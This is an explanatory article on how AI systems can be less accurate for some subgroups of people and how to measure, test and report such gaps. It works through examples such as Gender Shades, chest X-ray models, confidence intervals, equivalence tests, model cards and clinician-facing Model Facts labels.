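# Telling Users Where an AI System Is Less Accurate: Reporting Gaps Between Groups While the Model Stays the Same

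## What an accuracy gap is and what reporting it leaves unchanged

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that scores, sorts or recognises people can be more accurate for some people than for others. Software that reads chest X-rays may miss disease more often in women than in men, and software that analyses faces may misjudge dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people. An *accuracy gap* is a difference between subgroups in how often a system is right, or in how often it makes a particular kind of error. A *subgroup* is a part of the population that shares a trait, such as sex, age, ethnicity, skin tone or language, or a combination of such traits.

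Organisations often keep using a system after they learn of its accuracy gap. They may retrain or replace the model later, but in the meantime they can report the gap to the doctor who reads the output, the patient it concerns, or the authority that licensed the product. The system still makes the same mistakes about the same people after the gap is reported, so any benefit has to come from what those informed do differently.

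### How an average hides a gap

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases. It is correct on 96% of the 9,000 cases from group A and 80% of the 1,000 cases from group B, so it gets 9,440 right, or 94.4% overall. A buyer who sees only the overall figure cannot know that the error rate is five times as high for B (20%) as for A (4%). Even if accuracy for B fell to 50%, no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, the system would still be 91.4% accurate overall. To find such gaps, testers have to report results separately for each subgroup, which researchers call *disaggregated evaluation*.

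Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) made accuracy gaps a public matter with *Gender Shades*, which tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Two existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one, 86.2% in the other), so they assembled their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The products were 87.9% to 93.7% accurate overall, but their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits but accounted for at least 61% of the mistakes.

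Splitting the results by one trait at a time would have understated the problem. Microsoft's product misclassified 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Some of the African portraits were of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which had comparable resolution and a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and everyone Microsoft's product misclassified in that set was a darker-skinned woman. These figures are for gender classification and do not carry over to matching a face to an identity, which is what police forces use such software for.

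### The basic error rates

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a missed disease and a false alarm have different consequences. Suppose the 10,000 cases are patients, and one in five patients in each group has a certain disease. The counts below separate the two kinds of mistake and give the same 96% and 80% accuracy as before.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, marked positive | 1,620 | 120 |
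| Ill, marked negative | 180 | 80 |
| Healthy, marked positive | 180 | 120 |
| Healthy, marked negative | 7,020 | 680 |
| **Sensitivity** | 90% | 60% |
| **False positive rate** | 2.5% | 15% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 90% | 50% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of ill people whom the system finds. The *false positive rate* is the share of healthy people whom it wrongly marks as positive. *Positive predictive value* is the share of its positive results that are correct, which is what a doctor with a positive result most wants to know.

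Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the system tests 1,000 people, only 20 of whom are ill, with the low error rates it had for group A. It finds 18 of the ill and raises about 25 false alarms, so fewer than half of its positive results are correct. Plain accuracy also changes with how common a condition is, which makes some gaps hard to interpret. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for subgroups in which software for detecting an enlarged heart did badly, instead of relying on the usual categories. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the subgroups it found, but the share of patients with the condition ranged from 8% to 61%. This difference in frequency explained only part of the spread in accuracy. In the worst subgroup, the software was heavily skewed towards positive answers, and accuracy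 was 26 percentage points lower than for everyone else.

Most such systems produce a score, and scores above a *threshold* count as positive. Lowering the threshold for group B would find more of its ill members but also raise more false alarms among its healthy ones. It would not make the model better at telling the two apart. Buolamwini and Gebru criticised the makers of the products tested in *Gender Shades* for choosing the thresholds themselves and giving customers no way to adjust them.

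When a system states its confidence, *calibration* also matters, meaning that outputs given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Calibration can also hold on average but fail for one group. If a system gives 1,000 outputs at 80% confidence and is right in 756 of 900 cases from group A and 44 of 100 from group B, its stated confidence matches its overall accuracy but is badly misleading for group B.

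### Where gaps come from

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's error within a group into parts that call for different remedies. For squared error, the split is:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the best possible prediction and the average prediction from models of the same kind trained on different samples of data. Variance is how much these models' predictions differ from one sample to the next. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the inputs do not fully determine the answer.

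Having few examples of a group tends to raise a model's bias and variance for that group. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the expected pattern in three public X-ray collections. The model did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were less common in the collections. The model also did better on men than on women in all three.

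More examples do not always help. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, discuss an experiment in which chest X-ray models trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases. One likely reason is that breast tissue obscures part of the image. Ultrasound images of obese patients are lower quality for a similar reason. In other groups the cases are harder. Older patients more often have several illnesses at once, and a diagnosis may depend on hormone levels that nobody measured. These difficulties belong to the noise term, and reducing them requires a different measurement.

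Faulty labels also cause accuracy gaps. A model learns from past cases labeled as ill or healthy, and those labels can be wrong more often for one group. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) describes one way this happens. Doctors test some patients less, so illness in those patients goes unrecorded and the model learns from records that make them look healthier than they are. In other cases, developers choose a poor stand-in for what they want to predict. Petersen and colleagues describe a commercial model that used past healthcare spending to represent medical need, and so underestimated the need of people with poorer access to care.

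Bad labels do more damage when the model can tell the groups apart. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers deliberately marked a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative. The model largely recovered when the groups looked alike to it, because it learned from the correctly labelled group, but when they were easy to distinguish, performance fell mainly for the mislabelled group. Models can often distinguish groups easily in medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which human experts often cannot do. The models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and no single visible feature explained how. Leaving a patient's race out of the data therefore does not stop a model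 from treating the groups differently.

Labeling errors can also make accuracy checks unreliable. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) describes a simulation with mammograms in which the affected subgroup was images from one manufacturer's machines. Sensitivity for that subgroup was 0.898 when the validation images, which developers hold back to check and adjust a model, had correct labels, and 0.518 when they had biased labels. If the final test data contain the same systematic errors, a published table can show equal performance when performance is actually unequal. This problem is separate from the statistical uncertainty in figures for small groups.

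### The model and the system around it

A *model* is the mathematical part that turns an input into an output. The system around it includes the screen, the instructions, the threshold and the people who act on the result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses "model" for only the mathematical construct and "AI-enabled device" for the whole product in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

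A *fixed model* is one whose learned parameters, the numbers set in training, stay the same. Its maker can still publish figures for each subgroup, for instance in a model card, a short public document about the model's purpose, tests and weaknesses. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, can add a warning to the screen, move the threshold, train its staff or send certain cases to a human. Some of these measures reduce errors. If a hospital sent all 1,000 patients in group B to a specialist who is right 90% of the time, mistakes in that group would fall from 200 to 100 without any change to the model. The specialist would have to judge independently, because people sometimes follow a system's output when it is wrong.

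Deployers often leave a model unchanged because they don't control it. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) surveyed US hospitals in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Among those using predictive AI in 2024, 80% used models from their electronic health record supplier, and 50% used models they had developed themselves (many used both). About 74% had checked at least some of their models for bias. A hospital can therefore find an accuracy gap in a supplier's model whose parameters it cannot change.

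Regulation also slows changes to models. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer generally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has authorised the change in advance as part of a plan. The FDA kept this exception when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. Regulation explains only some fixed models in medicine, because the FDA regulates only a subset of healthcare AI as medical devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026).

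Retraining may also make the model less accurate for another group. If 80% is the best accuracy any model can reach for group B with the available data, a developer who insists on equal accuracy can get it only by lowering group A's accuracy from 96% to 80%. This adds 1,440 mistakes in group A without removing any in group B. Researchers call this *levelling down*, and Petersen and colleagues consider it especially hard to defend in medicine. They think most medical applications have a path to equal performance, though it may be long and require new kinds of measurement as well as data from more patients. Chen and colleagues likewise prefer collecting data to constraining the model. Where that takes years, an organisation has to decide what to tell people in the meantime.

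### Who could use the information

The deployer has the most options. It can refuse to buy the system, avoid using it for cases where it does badly, or pay for a second check. Someone in the organisation has to receive the figures and have the authority to act on them, and in hospitals that responsibility is often shared. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% of hospitals held more than one body or official accountable for evaluating predictive AI.

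The *user* is the person who reads an output and acts on it, and needs something more specific. A doctor who knows only that a model is "less accurate for group B" can't tell whether to distrust a positive result or a negative one. In the table above, a positive result for a patient in B is right only half the time, which is a reason to repeat the test before treating. A negative result misses illness in about one patient in ten, compared with one in 40 for group A. The doctor also has to know which group the patient belongs to, which is easy for age but much harder for skin tone or a combination of traits.

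The *affected person*, the one the output is about, could ask for a human review or offer other evidence, but may never learn that a system was involved. A regulator can demand tests, attach conditions to a product or keep it off the market.

Members of the public can do little about a single output, but they can embarrass a company. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products from *Gender Shades* and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. This is consistent with public naming having worked, but it is not proof, because there are no earlier results for those two companies. The improvement also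 came from new versions of the products, so it is evidence that publicity can get a system changed, but little evidence about whether a warning helps people who must keep using the old one.

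## Measuring a gap well enough to report it

Testing for an accuracy gap involves choosing the groups, finding out who belongs to each, picking a measure, calculating it with its uncertainty, and deciding what the result supports. A poor choice at any step can make the published gap unreliable, either by showing a gap where there is none or by hiding a real one.

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) distinguishes confirmatory evaluations, which aim to give conclusive evidence of a gap, from exploratory ones, which do not. A confirmatory evaluation has to account for every factor that can affect performance, including people's demographic traits, their behaviour and the surroundings. That is feasible only for a few groups in fairly simple settings, so most well-known disaggregated evaluations are exploratory.

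### Choosing the groups

If a model does badly on patients over 80, grouping everyone over 60 together will make the gap look smaller. But testers who choose groups after seeing the results can find almost any pattern, and a tester who keeps moving the boundary until a gap appears will probably exaggerate it.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) recommends naming the groups in advance. It presents the 29 STANDING Together recommendations on health data, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. The recommendations are voluntary, though a regulator or funder could make them compulsory.

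Testers should name the groups with known or suspected differences in health outcomes that are relevant to the system's intended use. They can identify these groups from earlier research, clinicians and people with relevant personal experience. The traits that matter vary from place to place, so there is no fixed list. Caste, for example, affects health in only some countries. Alderman and colleagues also want testers to look beyond the groups they named, in case the system works poorly for groups nobody thought to worry about.

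### Finding out who belongs to each group

A tester can't report accuracy by ethnicity without knowing people's ethnicity, and medical records often lack it. According to Alderman and colleagues, data on underserved groups are more likely to be inaccurate or marked "unknown". Anyone without a recorded ethnicity drops out of the comparison, so a group's reported accuracy will be too high if the model does worse on those people. Suppose a group has 1,000 patients, and the model is right for 90% of the 600 whose ethnicity is recorded and 70% of the 400 whose ethnicity is missing. The tester will report 90% accuracy for the group, when the true figure is 82%.

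The tester can't calculate that 82%, but can report how many people have no label and how accurate the model is for them as a separate category. Alderman and colleagues recommend stating the proportions recorded as "unknown", "other" and "prefer not to say", with reasons where possible. They also recommend checking whether the data have different limitations for these people.

Some organisations infer missing group labels, for instance by guessing ethnicity from a surname or postcode. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a model is right for 95% of group A and 85% of group B, and the guessing software labels 60 people as B, 20 of whom belong to A. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the model will be right for about 34 of the 40 true members of B and 19 of the 20 others. That is 53 of 60, or 88.3%, so the ten-point gap appears to be less than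 seven points. Alderman and colleagues prefer self-reported labels, and want dataset documentation to explain how any other labels were produced.

Sometimes there is a good reason not to collect a label. In some countries, a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to their imprisonment or execution. Where individual records would endanger people, Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing only totals for the dataset. Totals show which groups are in the data, but an outside tester can't use them to calculate the model's accuracy for each group.

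### Choosing what to measure

Two testers can examine the same model on the same patients and disagree about whether it has a gap, because they measured different things. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% *specificity* (the share of healthy people whom it correctly marks as negative) in two groups. The disease affects 20% of people in one group and 5% in the other. The positive predictive value in each group follows from these figures:

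positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, is 20% in one group and 5% in the other. Among 1,000 people in the first group, the model detects 180 of the 200 who are ill and wrongly flags 80 who are healthy, so 69% of its positive results are correct. Among 1,000 people in the second group, it detects 45 of the 50 who are ill and wrongly flags 95 who are healthy, so only 32% of its positive results are correct. A tester who compares only sensitivity, the share of ill people the model detects, will report no gap because it is 90% in both groups. Positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, differs by 37 percentage points.

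Both reports would be accurate, but they suit different readers. A regulator who wants to know whether the model detects the disease equally well in both groups needs sensitivity and specificity. A doctor interpreting a patient's positive result needs the positive predictive value, and would be misled by a report that the model "performs equally" for everyone.

The make-up of the test set can also hide a gap. Petrick, Chen and colleagues at the FDA (2023) explain in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* that testers may add extra ill patients when a disease is rare. If the extra patients differ from the usual ones only in being ill, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but positive predictive value rises. If half of the test patients in each group were ill, the model in the example would have a positive predictive value of 90% in both groups,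 and the report would not show the 37-point gap. A published positive predictive value is therefore of little use without the prevalence in the test set, and a hospital has to recalculate it for its own patients.

### Calculating the figure and its uncertainty

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 2,060 patients and knows for certain which group each belongs to. The model is right for 1,900 of 2,000 patients in group A (95%) and for 53 of 60 in group B (88.3%). Group B's figure is based on only seven mistakes, and the model might have made four or ten on another 60 patients.

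A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the hospital repeated the test many times with fresh patients, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true accuracy. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends the Wilson method for almost any sample size:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

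Here p is the observed share of correct outputs, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For group B, the interval is (0.883 + 0.032 ± 0.087) / 1.064, or 77.8% to 94.2%. For group A, with 2,000 patients, the interval is narrower, from 94.0% to 95.9%.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), but *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that it is unreliable and that the usual advice about when to trust it is wrong. The problem is most obvious when a model makes no mistakes in a small group. If all 20 outputs are correct, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty about the model's accuracy. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

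These formulas assume that cases are independent, but Petrick and colleagues point out that several images of one patient are not. Sixty scans from 20 patients carry less information than 60 scans from 60 patients, so a tester who treats each scan as an independent case will publish an interval that is too narrow.

The formulas also assume that the tester drew the cases at random, and a larger sample does not correct the error if the tester didn't. Kawano, Li and Parker demonstrated this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), using chatbot conversations in which users had rated every response. They drew samples that included rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then estimated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. The estimates were wrong by about as much in large samples as in small ones, and the 95% intervals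 contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A hospital that checks only the outputs its doctors complained about would have the same problem.

### Testing the difference

The hospital now wants to know whether the 6.7-point difference between A and B could be due to chance. *Fisher's exact test* gives a probability of about 3.3%, the *p-value*, of a result at least this unusual if the model were equally accurate for both groups. The z-test, a common shortcut, gives 2.2%, but NIST explains that it is only an approximation for large samples, and seven mistakes are too few to rely on it.

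Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%. This result meets that threshold if group B was the only group the hospital planned to compare with A, but it is weak grounds for announcing a gap. If the model had been right about one more patient in group B, the p-value would have been about 12%.

The result also fails if the hospital tested other groups and corrected for the extra comparisons. With a 5% limit, about one comparison in 20 will produce a false alarm when no gap exists, and 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The *Holm–Bonferroni method* controls this by ranking the p-values. The smallest has to be below 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next below 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. If the hospital had compared group A with just two others, and B had the smaller p-value, the limit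 for B would be 2.5%, so its p-value of 3.3% would be too high. A tester who names a few groups in advance can use a less strict limit for each, which makes real gaps easier to detect.

Even if the gap is real, its size is very uncertain. A 95% interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 0.7 to 17.2 percentage points. The hospital might ignore a gap near the low end of that range, but might stop using the model for group B if the gap were near the high end.

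Writing "There is no gap" would be worse, since group B's true accuracy could be as low as 78%. A p-value above 5% would not support that claim either, because p-values can only be evidence against the assumption of no difference (Halsey 2025, *Saying 'no' with confidence*). *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* describes how often scientists still write "no difference" when they mean they failed to detect one.

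To support a claim that no important gap exists, a tester can use an *equivalence test*. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure. The tester first sets limits within which a difference would be too small to matter, then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference has to fall inside the limits.

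Suppose the hospital decides that a gap under three points is acceptable. If the model had been right for 1,900 of 2,000 patients in each group, the interval would extend about 1.1 points either side of zero, and the hospital could say that any gap is acceptably small. If group B had only 60 patients and the model was right for 57 of them, accuracy would still be 95% in both groups, but the interval would extend about 4.7 points either side of zero, so the hospital could not rule out a gap larger than three points.

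### Combinations of traits

Testing combinations of traits, as *Gender Shades* did, quickly leaves little data for each group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a test set of 5,000 US patients with diabetes. It included 2,689 women, 620 of whom were over 80, but only six of those were Hispanic. If a model were right about five of the six, the Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from 44% to 97%.

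Dividing the patients by sex, four age bands and four ethnic categories gave 32 groups, nearly half with fewer than 25 patients. Testers often leave out such small groups or merge them into an "other" category, which may combine people for whom the model works well with people for whom it does not.

Herlihy and colleagues propose using information from related groups. The 620 women over 80 and the Hispanic patients of other ages say something about how the model will do on Hispanic women over 80. Leaving out some clinical details, their regression describes each group like this:

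accuracy = baseline + effect of sex + effect of age + effect of ethnicity + effect of this exact combination

A penalty pulls each effect towards zero unless the data support it. The formula returns each group's raw figure if there is no penalty, and the same figure for every group if the penalty is very heavy. Testers find the best setting, which lies in between, by checking how well different settings predict data they held back.

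Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on 73,988 hospital admissions. They treated these as the whole population, so that they knew the true figures, and drew repeated samples of 5,000. For groups of 25 patients or fewer, the method's estimates were much closer to the true figures than the raw figures were. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

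The improvement is an average over many groups, and an unusual group can lose by it. In the standard model that Kawano and colleagues build on, the pooled estimate is a weighted average of a group's own figure and the figure that the other groups would predict for it. The weight on its own figure is:

weight = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here σ² measures how much groups' true accuracy varies around the prediction, and d measures how uncertain the group's own figure is. Group B's 88.3% has a standard error of about 4.1 percentage points. If groups typically lie two points from the prediction, the weight on B's own figure is 4 / (4 + 17), or about 0.19. If the prediction for B is 94%, its pooled estimate is 92.9%. The pooled estimate is the better guess if B resembles other groups. But if the model is right only 88% of the time for B, pooling has hidden most of the gap. A tester who publishes a pooled estimate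 should therefore publish the raw count next to it.

### Searching for weak subgroups

Testers may also fail to think of the groups for which a model does worst. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) developed a method that searches for these groups automatically. They tried it on a model they had built, similar to one already in use, that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They tested the model on 60,998 stays at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network.

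They measured performance by the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. The model's overall AUROC was 0.986. They also trained a baseline model, which had an AUROC of 0.944, and treated any lower value as poor.

Subbaswamy and colleagues first used 91 features, such as age, sex, other illnesses and how the patient came to the hospital, to find the part of the data on which the model did worst. Performance on the worst tenth of the data fell below 0.944. They then used a second program to look for simple rules, with at most three features each, that described the patients in that tenth. Finally, they tested whether performance in each group was significantly below 0.944, applied the Holm–Bonferroni method and discarded small effects.

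Thirteen groups remained. The model did worst on patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, with an AUROC of 0.81 among 562 patients. Its AUROC was 0.91 for patients with sepsis and 0.93 for patients transferred from a nursing facility. Nine of the 13 groups combined two or more features, so a tester who checked one feature at a time would have missed them. Most of the groups were defined by illness rather than age or sex, which makes a warning easier to apply, because a doctor can usually see from the record whether a patient has anaemia or sepsis.

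An exhaustive search is more thorough but harder to use. Subbaswamy and colleagues ran an existing program that checks every combination of up to two features, 34,716 in all, and it flagged 748 groups. These included all 13 from the faster method, but many of the rest contained nearly the same patients under different descriptions. In a simulation with one planted weak group, the exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and the faster method 83%.

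Testing this many combinations needs a statistical correction. Without one, a test with a 5% significance threshold would falsely flag about 1,700 of the 34,716 combinations even if the model were equally good for everyone. Subbaswamy and colleagues present their method as a source of hypotheses for experts to examine, and they could not check the 13 groups on patients from outside the hospital network. A tester who uses this method to find a group the model serves poorly should confirm the result on new patients before warning anyone about it.

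No search can find a group that is missing from the data. If the test set has no patients with HIV, the search will not reveal that the model performs poorly for them.

### When the groups themselves differ

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally when the groups differ in their health or circumstances. A gap can therefore be real and precisely measured without being a fault of the model.

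Suppose a blood test sorts patients into clear cases, of whom 2% are ill, and borderline cases, of whom 40% are ill. These rates are the same in groups A and B. A model that has only the test result and must label each patient ill or healthy will make the fewest mistakes by calling everyone healthy. It is right for 98% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones. If 10% of group A and 40% of group B are borderline, the model is 94.2% accurate for A and 82.8% accurate for B. It treats patients with the same test result identically and makes as few mistakes as possible with that information, yet its accuracy differs by 11.4 points between the groups.

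Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check whether the mix of cases explains a gap. The tester reweights the whole test population until its mix of cases matches group B's, then compares the model's accuracy on the reweighted population with its accuracy for B. In the example both are 82.8%, so the mix of cases explains the gap. If accuracy for B were still lower after reweighting, something else would be wrong, such as the same blood test result meaning something different in group B.

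They applied the check to US census data. When a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, differences in the recorded characteristics of ethnic groups explained much of the variation in performance. When a model predicted whether people had public health insurance, those differences generally did not explain it. Giving the insurance model each person's race or ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group, so part of the problem lay with the model.

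Matching reweighted figures do not prove that a model is good. A model that called every borderline patient ill would be right in only 40% of borderline cases, but the reweighted figures would still match because that rate would be the same in both groups. The right feature to reweight by depends on how the groups differ. If they differ only in how common a disease is, and the disease looks the same in both, the tester should match the groups on illness instead of on test results. Pfohl and colleagues warn that if the data leave out some kinds of patient, as a specialist clinic's records leave out people who were never referred, neither the ordinary comparison nor the reweighted one may be valid without assumptions about who is missing.

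A doctor treating someone in group B needs the warning whatever the explanation, because the output is wrong for 17% of such patients, compared with 6% in group A. The explanation matters more to people trying to close the gap, because these mistakes are noise, which more data from group B would not reduce.

### Reporting what the test could not show

If a report lists only the gaps that testers confirmed, readers can't tell whether the model did well on an unlisted group or was never tested on it. A hospital might reasonably rely on a model that did well in a large test of patients like its own, but it should be much more careful with one that nobody has tested on such patients.

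Alderman and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a lack of data explicitly. Testers should give the performance for every group they named in advance, with its confidence interval, and explain any figure that they could not calculate because the group was absent from the data. Applied to the hospital's model, with three points as the smallest gap that matters, this leads to statements like these:

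| Evidence | What the hospital can report |
|---|---|
| No patients from the group, or no record of who belongs to it | Not tested on this group, and why |
| 53 of 60 correct, compared with 1,900 of 2,000 | 88.3% correct (95% interval 78% to 94%); too few patients to establish or rule out an important gap |
| The whole interval for the difference is above three points | Less accurate for this group, with the likely size of the gap |
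| The whole interval for the difference is within three points of zero | Tested, and any gap is probably smaller than three points |

Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences between groups in how often the diabetes model missed patients who would return to hospital within 30 days. Because the intervals were so wide, they concluded that the samples were too small to settle the question and declined to call the model equally accurate for all groups.

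Alderman and colleagues also want developers to treat an uncertain result as a risk, state what it could mean for patients and plan how to manage it. For group B, a specialist could check the model's outputs while the hospital collects more cases. The hospital would need about 440 patients from group B to narrow the interval to roughly three points either side.

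## Model cards, labels and public tests: where the figures are published

A hospital that has measured its model's accuracy for group B still has to put the result where someone will read it. Developers usually publish such figures in a document that comes with the model, and each buyer has to look them up. For face recognition and a few other technologies, a public body also tests the products and publishes its own results.

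### The model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release every model with a *model card*, a one- or two-page document with nine sections. As an example, they wrote one for a smile detector, which decides whether the person in a photograph is smiling.

| Section | What the developer states | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
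| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and unsuitable uses | Finding smiling photos; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance, and which of these the tests covered | Gender and age tested; skin type, camera and lighting not tested |
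| Metrics | Error rates, threshold, method for uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and reasons for choosing them | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same details, or at least the mix of groups | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Error rates by gender, by age and by both |
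| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps taken to reduce them | All the people are public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Missing groups, further tests needed | No data on race or skin type; only two genders |

A model card's section on factors separates what the developers expect to matter from what they tested. Mitchell and colleagues expected skin type to affect a smile detector, but the CelebA dataset had no labels for it, so they listed it as relevant but untested. A reader can see that good overall results don't show how well the detector works for dark-skinned people.

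The quantitative analyses include "unitary" results, for one trait at a time, and "intersectional" results, for combinations of traits. Mitchell and colleagues explain why both are needed with a failed 1976 lawsuit, in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges rejected her claim because the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in factory jobs, so a Black woman had no chance of being hired.

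The smile detector's *false discovery rate*, the share of positive results that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for any other group. The model also missed a larger share of real smiles among men as a whole than among women. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might be a poor choice for a diverse audience.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a second card for software that scores how "toxic" an online comment is, and showed the results for two versions side by side. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better. Because a card for the wrong version would have misled readers, they want a new card with every release. They also warned that a card depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and also recommended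 outside audits.

Dataset documentation, such as the *Datasheets for Datasets* format, describes the data instead of the model. A datasheet might show that a training set contains few patients over 80, but a doctor would still have to guess how often the model is wrong about them. Such guesses are risky, because even the X-ray models trained only on women sometimes did worse on women than on men. Mitchell and colleagues suggested publishing both model cards and dataset documentation.

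### A label for clinicians

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) introduces a one-page document for doctors and nurses. The idea followed a meeting about a model that predicts, on arrival, which patients are likely to die in the hospital. The model was meant to prompt earlier conversations about palliative care and the goals of treatment, but someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

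Researchers at Microsoft described an older model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. These patients did better because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A doctor who used the model to decide who needed intensive care might have denied them the treatment that was keeping them alive.

The "Model Facts" label imitates the information that comes with food and medicines. It gives the model's name, version and location, a summary, how the model calculates its score, how well it performed, directions for use, and warnings. Sendak and colleagues filled one in for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It warns clinicians not to use the model:

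- in settings where nobody has evaluated it
- after a patient's first episode of sepsis
- in intensive care without further evaluation
- to assign treatment automatically

A clinician can act on these warnings without knowing any statistics. Sendak and colleagues contrast them with the AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients, which gives no guidance to a doctor who has just received an alert. They also want each hospital that adopts a model to issue a new label with results from its own patients.

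The label has no separate section for results by subgroup, although a hospital could add a warning about a particular subgroup. *Benchmarking bias* (2023) found that none of the model cards proposed for healthcare that it reviewed discussed the importance of reporting performance by traits such as sex, age or race. Sendak and colleagues offered their label as a starting point and did not test whether it helps. The "Drug Facts" boxes they cited as a model for communicating risk had already been through several randomised trials.

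### What clinicians want to know

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. They showed each person a model card, a Model Facts label and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for academic papers about prediction models. All three described the same model. The participants liked the model card least and the first page of Model Facts most, but thought none of the three was sufficient.

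Clinicians wanted above all to compare their patient with the patients whose data trained the model. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered, and whom the developers had left out, such as pregnant women or people with a high body mass index. One wondered whether a model built on patients at one stage of a disease would work for patients at the next. Like a datasheet, this information is only an indirect guide to accuracy, and test results for similar patients would be a better one.

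They also wanted to know what the performance figures meant in practice. One pointed out that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 can still be bad if its balance of sensitivity and specificity doesn't suit the clinical question. Others found it hard to tell whether a figure was good enough to base a treatment on. Clinicians and experts suggested reporting false positives and false negatives, which doctors already know from their training.

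Both groups wanted clear limits on use, but disagreed about how to enforce them. Some experts favoured software that blocks predictions outside the model's scope, or at least shows a pop-up. Several clinicians wanted to judge for themselves whether a patient fell within scope. One said that some patients in their sixties function like people over 80, while some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests. Clinicians also worried that colleagues would tire of pop-ups and ignore disclaimers. The experts complained that developers often write the limitations section too vaguely, partly because they lack the clinical knowledge to say what is dangerous.

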